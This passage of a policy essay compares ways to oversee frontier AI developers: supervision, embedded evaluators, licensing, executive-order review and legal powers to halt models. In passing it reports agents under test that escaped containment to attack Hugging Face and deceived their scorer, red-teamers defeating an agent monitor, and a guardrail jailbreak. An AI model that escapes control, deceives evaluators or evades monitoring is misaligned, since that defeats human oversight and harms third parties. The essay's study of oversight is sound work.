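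State law may give the accord some indirect force. All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor checking its safeguards could therefore be breaking the law, though one that never hired an auditor and said nothing about it probably would not be.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could spread good practice, but the signatories could also come to treat a common standard as a maximum, as in the European carmakers' cartel.

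### From information requests to supervision

Auditors mostly answer questions set in advance. The European Commission's AI Office can ask new ones, as it did when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents in November, and developers have to answer. Officials can therefore follow up on a surprising answer without waiting for next year's audit. But they must know enough to ask, which is hard when they first learn of some incidents from the press.

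Supervision is meant to reduce this problem by giving officials continuing access to a firm's staff, documents and systems, and discretion to demand changes. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, observe meetings, interview employees at every level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. A supervisor who follows one company for years can learn which managers know about a problem and which reports tend to leave it out.

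In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills argues that frontier AI needs this kind of oversight. The technology changes too quickly for detailed rules, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a government that writes strict rules now may choose the wrong ones. Supervisors could begin by collecting information and passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or require changes to a model. They would also see models that a company uses internally and has not announced.

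The July attack supports Wills on this last point. The danger arose during internal training and testing, when no release was due. A supervisor in regular contact with OpenAI's security team might have heard about the 27 June alarm within a day or two, but might also have accepted the on-call staff's judgement that the test could continue.

In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervising an industry only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

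It is hard to show that nothing else will work. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so there is little evidence yet of how well mandatory audits of frontier developers work. A government that feared an irreversible accident could reasonably decide not to wait for that evidence. But it would be relying on a judgement about what audits are likely to miss, and it should revise that judgement if the audits turn out well.

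Whether supervision would work depends largely on an agency's staff, because without skilled people it would have little idea how to use its wide powers. Wills acknowledges that agencies would have to compete with the industry for staff, and suggests attracting people by offering them real decision-making authority and the chance to do public service.

Wide discretion also makes supervisors hard to hold to account. Suppose a supervisor finds that a developer's model sometimes lies about its work and asks the developer to delay it for two months, but lets a rival release a model with a similar fault. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, or the supervisor may have made a mistake or may get on better with the rival's staff. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the evidence is confidential. The delayed developer may not want to complain about an official it has to deal with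 every week.

Wills accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, although he thinks they often use it well. He also warns that companies may not know how to comply, that supervisors may block useful products, and that their access to company secrets may attract hackers. Written reasons for each major decision, open to confidential review by a court, would help with the first two problems but would slow the supervisor down, and speed is one of the main reasons for having supervision.

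### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can allow similar access without a new law. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI promised a similar approach.

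Anthropic has since carried out much of this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These conversations may matter as much as the documents, because an employee may mention a worry over lunch that never reaches a formal risk report.

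NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

METR had less independence in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report. Other evaluators at Anthropic still have less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

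METR published reviews of two other parts of that risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, so METR must have done some of the work earlier. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This was useful, but well short of continuing access.

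Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. The Federal Reserve's teams were about three times as large, but the biggest banks employ far more people than Anthropic. Krell is probably right that much will go unread. The evaluators could still do useful work if they checked a few important claims thoroughly and made clear what they had left out.

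A larger team of evaluators would still need the company's consent. Without it, voluntary evaluators cannot enter the company, compel employees to answer questions, or demand files the company withholds. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which creates a conflict of interest. A law could require access and change how evaluators are chosen, but it would then create much of the supervision that Wills proposes.

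### When an inspector can look but not order

An inspector's findings can change what a developer does even if the inspector cannot give orders. The simplest case is a fault that the developer did not know about and wants to fix. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI had good reason to want to know about the gaps in its monitoring system.

Information can also help in the version of the pacing game in which each developer would be careful if it were sure its rival was too. Evaluators inside each company could provide that assurance without anyone having to order a slowdown. Amodei similarly regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to pace development.

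In the original game, however, both companies would still rush even if an inspector told them exactly how dangerous their models were, because knowing about a danger to outsiders does not change the companies' profits. The inspector's findings would have to reach someone who could change those profits, such as a customer, a court or a legislature.

Inspectors and developers may also disagree about the evidence. An inspector who objected when OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June could have appealed to senior managers, who might have listened. If they had not, the inspector could only have published, which takes time and could reveal a weakness to attackers.

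A powerless inspector could make matters worse if customers or officials took its presence as a sign of approval. METR can reduce this risk by publishing the limits of its access, as it has promised to do, but many people will remember only that independent experts were present.

An inspector does not need the power to give orders if another official has it and can act quickly. New York's new office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and Illinois and California have similar arrangements. But none of the three state laws lets any official halt a model because of what a report contains.

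## Requiring permission before training or release

Licensing requires a developer to produce evidence that persuades officials its model is acceptable. Officials can refuse a licence because test results are missing, whereas under inspection alone, a developer that withholds a worrying result loses nothing unless someone finds out.

### Licences, permits and approvals

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier AI development into assembling the computers, training the model and putting it to use. A government could require permission at any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Other proposals would license the company. The table compares a licence for the developer, a permit for a training run and approval of a finished model.

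| | Developer licence | Training permit | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The company, every few years | The company, before each large training run, and perhaps the owner of the data centre | The company, before each release |
| Main evidence | Its security, staff, safety procedures and past conduct | The planned computing power, the security of the site and a forecast of what the model will be able to do | Test results and safeguards for the finished model |
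| Who could decide | A new agency, or the legislature | An agency that understands large computing facilities | An agency with its own testers, or one advised by a testing institute |
| What an appeal would dispute | Whether the company is fit to operate | Whether the forecast is reasonable | Whether the results justify a refusal |

A developer licence is weak evidence that any particular model is safe, since a careful company can still build a dangerous one. Approving each model before release rests on much better evidence but comes late. Smith points out that a foreign government could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone applied to release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in training and testing, so a rule about releases would not have applied to them.

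A training permit would apply early enough, but officials would have to decide before anyone had seen the model. They could set conditions, such as keeping agents off the internet. OpenAI already meant to do that in July and failed, so a permit would have helped only if someone had checked the package server that the agents used to reach the internet.

Smith finds no obvious place for a licensing office in the American government. The Commerce Department has experience with model testing and chip exports, while the Energy Department has national laboratories and experience handling nuclear secrets. He also considers a new agency. Whichever body did the licensing would need its own experts, and he thinks speed might be its most important quality.

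Appeals also need to be fast. American courts can generally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. That works fairly well for a company that has lost its licence, especially if a judge lets it keep operating in the meantime. It helps much less when a company has been unable to get a single model approved, because the model may be out of date before the court rules. A panel of outside experts that must decide within a few weeks would be a more practical first step, with the courts available afterwards.

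### The 2023 proposal

The idea of licensing frontier AI became prominent in 2023. Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The most influential academic version was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of its 24 listed contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

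The paper identifies three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once many people can use it, and models can spread quickly. It calls for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply.

Licensing is only one option for that last task. A government could instead let a supervisory authority penalise developers that break the standards. A licensing regime would cover the deployment of frontier models "and potentially" their development. That caution is understandable because Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 yet had the dangerous abilities that worried them. They wanted rules for models that *could* have such abilities, because proof might come only after release. They also admitted that their definition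 of a frontier model was too imprecise to use in law.

### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process close to model approval. A developer may ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

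Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. A later draft set the review period at 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could complete the review during their other preparations and release on schedule. Hassabis's proposed standards body would also use a 30-day period.

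The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless describes the order as building "significant institutional architecture" for review before release. A later government that wanted compulsory approval would already have a benchmark, trained reviewers and an established waiting period. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, suggests that the administration hoped to get much the same result as mandatory approval through voluntary participation.

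*The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article by Conner (2026), describes the arrangement in its title as a "de facto" licensing system. Whether that is fair depends on what happens to a developer that declines. It can legally release its model anyway, but it may hesitate to offend a government that buys AI services and can harm it in other ways. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware that officials could use the new process against companies in conflict with the administration.

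A formal licence would at least give such a company some protection, because an applicant can usually read the criteria, ask for reasons and go to court. The June order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner. A developer that suspects unfair treatment may have no formal decision to appeal against.

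### Proposals for compulsory permission

The mildest compulsory scheme is in a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. They introduced it in September 2025 and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *S. 2938* (2025). The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme, and nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with it. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Officials apparently could not block a model because of a bad result if its developer had cooperated fully with the evaluation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

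The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

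The bill seems to combine all three kinds of permission. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the department would license developers and authorise advanced training, and that its secretary alone would set and update the threshold for "advanced" AI. An adjustable threshold is sensible because California's fixed limit failed when o1-mini did so well with less computing power. But giving the secretary sole control over it lets one political appointee decide which companies need permission.

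Violators could face up to 20 years in prison and a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

With penalties that severe, the definition of superintelligence matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the Los Angeles Times describes systems that *exceed* human ability. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and no permit would be available for a prohibited model. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that a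 developer could hardly test directly.

Development could resume only once the department was running and had established its rules, so any delay in hiring staff or writing rules would prolong the pause, an effect its sponsors may welcome. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), objects that banning advances in AI would hold back medical research and raise costs for families. His objection is strong against a permanent ban on useful systems but weaker against a short pause, whose harm would depend on how quickly the department did its work.

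On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would license AI companies the way the federal government charters national banks. It is not yet a bill. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before releasing them.

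Lina Khan, who had said that existing law could deal with dangerous AI products, endorsed the framework. She compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public conditions before doing business.

Having Congress decide on the largest charters would make the decisions visible and give them democratic authority. It would also invite every large developer to lobby legislators for its survival. A company that lost would have almost nowhere to appeal, because a court cannot order Congress to pass a law. The charter's other conditions, including union representation on the board and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A developer with excellent safeguards could still lose its charter for owning a data centre. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is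 unclear which businesses would have to apply.

Neither Sanders's summary nor Broadband Breakfast's account of the charter describes an appeal process, but there is still time to write one. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors of the Senate evaluation bill and the superintelligence ban would have to reintroduce them.

### Why approval works for medicines

Amodei has compared AI with aviation, but supporters of licensing more often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it.

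Because the FDA can refuse a drug, companies run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the agency's methods closely. Those tests give the agency better grounds for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments, and the decision itself costs relatively little. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval it will soon need again.

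This incentive could work well on AI developers, which release new models often and depend on them to keep customers. It would be stronger than a $1 million fine. It would also discourage misconduct unrelated to the model under review, since a developer caught hiding an incident could expect closer questioning the next time it applied.

Carpenter and Ezell explain what makes it possible to require approval for medicines, without taking a position on whether that is the best way to regulate them. The regulated product is a particular molecule, and the agency knows which firm is responsible for it. Researchers know many of the ways drugs hurt people, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for measuring how often this happens. Companies register their trials and run them in hospitals and clinics, where other professionals can observe them. Selling a drug secretly on a large scale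 is difficult because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it. There are also few enough firms for the agency to manage.

Frontier AI meets the last condition easily, since only a few companies build the leading models. It fits several of the others badly.

A regulator that approves AI models must decide which changes need new approval. A drug on sale is the same molecule that passed the trial, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, and a customer can give it new tools or connect it to hundreds of other agents. Requiring approval for every change would create a constant backlog, while requiring it for none would let a developer win approval for a weaker version and then make it more powerful. Sacks says the June order is meant to cover only a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, leaving out minor updates. That is a reasonable compromise, but someone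 still has to test each update to find out whether it is minor.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign, because one company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product. The product could be dangerous even if each company was careful with its own part.

**Unknown forms of harm.** Carpenter and Ezell refer to "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities to what might happen. Drug testers know to check for liver damage, but before this year few AI safety testers would have thought to check whether hundreds of agents could organise an attack through folder names. A regulator can require tests only for the dangers it has thought of, so a model that passes them all may still be dangerous in some other way.

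A drug trial with 100 volunteers usually limits any harm to those volunteers, although a treatment containing a live virus could be an exception. Harm from an AI test has no such natural limit. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Compulsory testing could therefore create some of the danger it is meant to detect, unless the regulator also sets standards for the computers used for the tests.

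Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can also benefit from a product before releasing it, by using the model to write software or conduct research. If approval were slow, a developer might keep its best model for internal use, which a rule covering only releases would not restrict. Officials worried about internal use would also need to require training permits or conduct regular inspections.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI, but suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of regulation and from better testing methods. Mandatory testing without a veto, as in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would be one way to do that.

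### Enforcement and competition

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2023. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, this monitoring would have to cover more computers in more countries. They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

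Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million to train. Its developer used 384 chips for 60 days, enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations at full speed. The threshold of 10²⁶ in the American state laws is about 160 times higher. At the lowest rental price they list, a training run of that size would have cost nearly $130 million. Newer chips are more efficient, but a law with that threshold is still aimed at companies with a great deal of money, which are few enough for a regulator to know them all.

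Their more important premise, that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, still holds. They cite image recognition, where training a system to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same trend, a $130 million model would cost $1 million after about nine years, or after four and a half if costs fell twice as fast. So a licence can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but will probably not prevent it.

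A delay of a few years looks more valuable now than it did in 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations at first and to about 200 from June, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Even a delay of several months can help if people use it for that kind of work, but otherwise it only postpones the danger.

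Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made a different objection at Brookings in February 2024. The FCC manages more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, these licences came to protect the businesses that held them, because a licence shuts out competitors and the resulting profits buy political influence. He also compared open AI models with pirate radio stations, which are easy to set up and broadcast without the required licence. His agency closed one that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

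The comparison with the airwaves is only partly convincing. A broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody because two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, whereas a safety licence, like a driving licence, can go to every applicant that qualifies. Safety licensing may still favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, but the remedies for that differ from those for a shortage of frequencies.

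Wheeler's favourite example, the toy Tickle Me Elmo, also weakens part of his argument. He praises the FCC's standards for devices that emit radio signals, which the toy had to meet. A manufacturer must have such a device certified before selling it, so the rule is a form of product approval. His evidence is much stronger against exclusive licences for a few large companies than against testing products before sale. He does want a new federal agency to set and enforce standards for AI.

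His point about open models has become more serious. In 2024 he could describe them as weaker but good enough for many purposes. He wanted regulators to concentrate on practical harms such as fraud and discrimination, and he treated a loss of control over AI as a more distant worry. After Mythos and the July attack, questions about dangerous capabilities are harder to put off. A licensing authority could not control an open model with comparable hacking skills once people had copied it, so officials would have to decide before release whether to allow it. They would also need help from other governments, because Americans can download models published abroad.

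Kapoor and Narayanan add that licensing could make AI less safe by leaving only a few companies in business. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all. They would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and examine advanced models. A licensing authority could get some of that benefit by requiring outside examination before approval, but it could not make up for a shortage of independent developers.

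### One hundred models and an imperfect test

Even a well-run authority will make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which are dangerous. The authority's test catches four of the five and wrongly flags 10% of the 95 safe ones, or 9.5 on average. It therefore flags an average of 13.5 models, about 30% of which are dangerous, and approves the other 86.5, including one dangerous model.

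A test that sounds accurate is therefore wrong about most of the models it flags, because safe models are far more common than dangerous ones. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, just 7% or 8% of the flagged models would actually be dangerous.

The authority may still have reason to use the test. Suppose that holding back a safe model for a year loses $200 million of benefits, and that a year is long enough to make a dangerous model safe. The authority could release all 100 models, hold back only the flagged ones, or hold back all of them. The table gives the total cost of each policy, in billions of dollars, for three levels of expected harm from releasing a dangerous model.

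| Expected harm per dangerous model | Release everything | Follow the test | Hold back everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **1.5** | 2.2 | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | **11.9** | 19 |
| 50 | 250 | 51.9 | **19** |

The middle row might describe a dangerous model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Following the test costs $10 billion in expected harm from the dangerous model that passes and $1.9 billion from holding back safe ones. This is much less than the cost of releasing every model, even though about 70% of the refusals are mistaken.

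Let *D* be the cost of delaying a safe model and *M* the expected harm from releasing a dangerous one. Following the test is better than releasing every model if *M* + 9.5*D* < 5*M*, which means *M* is more than about 2.4 times *D*. It is better than holding every model back if *M* + 9.5*D* < 95*D*, which means *M* is less than 85.5 times *D*. With these figures, the test is worth following when the expected harm is between $475 million and about $17 billion. A licence does more harm than good below that range, and even a model that passes is too risky to release above it.

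People who agree about the test can therefore disagree about licensing. Castro emphasises the medicines and lower prices that people would lose because of a delay. Sanders and Casar emphasise the possible loss of human control, so the two sides may be focusing on different rows of the table.

The calculation leaves out the time every model spends waiting for a decision. If delay costs $200 million per model per year, a 90-day review of 100 models would cost about $4.9 billion, more than twice as much as all the mistaken refusals. Including that cost would raise the minimum harm that justifies following the test from $475 million to about $1.7 billion. A 30-day review would cost about $1.6 billion, or almost nothing if developers did their other preparations at the same time. These figures support Sacks's enthusiasm for the shorter period.

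Appeals can also cause harm. If every developer with a flagged model could demand an independent second test of the same quality, the number of safe models held back would fall from 9.5 to about 1. But dangerous models released would rise from 1 to 1.8, because developers would also appeal some correct refusals and win. In this example, the second test reduces the total cost only if the expected harm is below about $2.1 billion. For more dangerous technology, developers who appeal should have to present new evidence or identify a mistake, because simply repeating the test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

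All of this assumes that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. A drug does not act differently because it is being tested, but the agents in the July attack knew they were being tested and tried to deceive their scorer. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill lists the concealment of true capabilities among the incidents it covers.

Suppose some of the dangerous models behave well when tested, so the test catches only one of the five. In the middle row of the table, following the test then costs $41.9 billion, and the best policy becomes holding every model back, which costs $19 billion. The test is worth following only if the expected harm is between $1.9 billion and about $4.3 billion. A less reliable test weakens the case for licensing when the danger is small, but strengthens the case for a general pause when the danger is large.

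The authority might not notice the change, because flagging 10.5 models instead of 13.5 could easily look like evidence that developers were becoming more careful. To discover the mistake, officials would have to compare the test results with what the models later did in ordinary use, after the authority had already given its permission. Both Smith and Anderljung and colleagues would continue to monitor models after release for this kind of reason.

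## Stopping a model and punishing a developer

If an oversight body can halt models but does not license them, a developer may train and release models until an official notices a danger and justifies an order. The public bears the risk in the meantime. Licensing instead makes the developer wait for approval.

In the example of 100 models, five of them dangerous, suppose an overseer has the same test but no licensing power, and enough staff to check only 30 models, chosen at random. It checks them soon enough after release that any model it stops has done no harm. On average, it stops 1.2 dangerous models and wrongly halts 2.85 safe ones. If each dangerous model would do $10 billion of expected harm, the total cost is about $38.6 billion, compared with about $16.8 billion under a licensing authority with a 90-day review and $50 billion with no overseer.

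The power to halt is the cheapest of the three when the expected harm is between $475 million and about $2.2 billion, because most safe models reach customers without delay. An overseer that knew which 30 models to suspect would do much better, but it would probably need inspectors to identify them.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The American government has already used an export law to halt two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails for public use. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw both models. He refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

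At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

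Formally, this was a licensing requirement. The Harvard Law Review explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement acted as a halt because it applied without warning to products already in use. Nobody has settled whether an AI model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Rozenshtein found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

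Anthropic said that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made much the same point in an open letter (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible.

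On 26 June, Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also built a safeguard against the original jailbreak.

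That safeguard is a benefit, though Anthropic might have built it anyway. The Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety. A legal technology firm sued the government over what it called "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. People who used the models to find and repair security flaws also lost access to them for up to 18 days. The value of the shutdown depends on whether anyone would have used the jailbreak for a serious attack in that time, and the government has published no evidence that they would.

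Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no proportionate remedies. The June order was meant to be partial and exempted American users. It became total because Anthropic could not separate American users from the others, so an official who wants a partial halt has to know what the developer's systems can do.

### Three designs for a halt

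Anthropic has since sent members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft is private, so what follows relies on a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table compares the draft with the EU's AI Act, which is in force, and with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, as introduced in July.

| | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
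|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk, with no minimum amount of harm | A "present or impending" risk on the same scale as in Anthropic's draft, from a longer list of causes |
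| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The European Commission, whose AI Office does the work | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard of proof | Up to the judge, unless the draft sets one | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons |
| Speed | As fast as the court | No fixed timetable | Immediate once the developer receives the order |
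| Appeal | Presumably to a higher federal court | To the EU's courts | To a hearing run by the Commerce Department, then to a federal court |

**Anthropic's draft** is the narrowest. It would take the power to suspend a model away from every federal agency except Commerce. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has come close to $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Commerce could act on the risk of such harm, but it would have to persuade a judge to accept a forecast without a precedent.

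The list of grounds for a halt also seems to have become shorter. Quartz (2026) reported four in the policy framework that Anthropic published in June, and the fourth was AI that speeds up AI development. Baker Botts does not mention that one, although in September Amodei made it one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Anthropic may have decided that a judge could not easily tell when faster research becomes an imminent danger. But if Baker Botts's summary is complete, the company's bill would give the government no way to stop the development that worries its chief executive most, unless one of the other three dangers was already close.

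In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority "to block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The company seems to want this power to be strong but held by few people. Three senators were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays another outlet's unnamed sources. One reported disagreement was over giving Commerce an "ongoing injunction power". That would be consistent with Anthropic wanting a judge to approve each halt, but second-hand reports of private negotiations are weak evidence.

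**The EU AI Act** lets officials start with a milder measure. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, and can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. It can therefore order a developer to fix a weak safeguard long before anyone expects 50 deaths.

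Restrictions, withdrawals and recalls apply to products on the market, so, like release licences, they are a poor fit for the July attack on Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a certain safeguard is missing. It would have to state what would end it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how.

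The Secretary could not use these orders to correct lesser faults. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm, but the government can act only on very large events. If the July attack had been reported under this bill as a loss of control, the Secretary could have stopped OpenAI's training only by finding that it presented an imminent risk of catastrophe.

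According to another post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the under secretary who would advise on these orders would also have to write the detailed rules, license outside assessors, review incident reports and collect fees. With few staff, an office that busy could easily miss a report that needed an answer the same day.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes orders against systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm, whereas Crowell & Moring describes orders when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. On the second description, officials would have to wait for a disaster before ordering a shutdown.

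### Political misuse and slow courts

An official who can switch off a company's main product can use that power to settle a quarrel. The June order came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and shortly after Amodei refused a request from senior officials. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers it had vetted, and OpenAI agreed. Lau and colleagues quote Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the administration's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, as saying that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

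One innocent explanation is that officials were alarmed after another company reported a flaw in a model with unusual hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI also suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. But Anthropic says the letter gave no specific national security rationale, so outsiders had little to judge it by.

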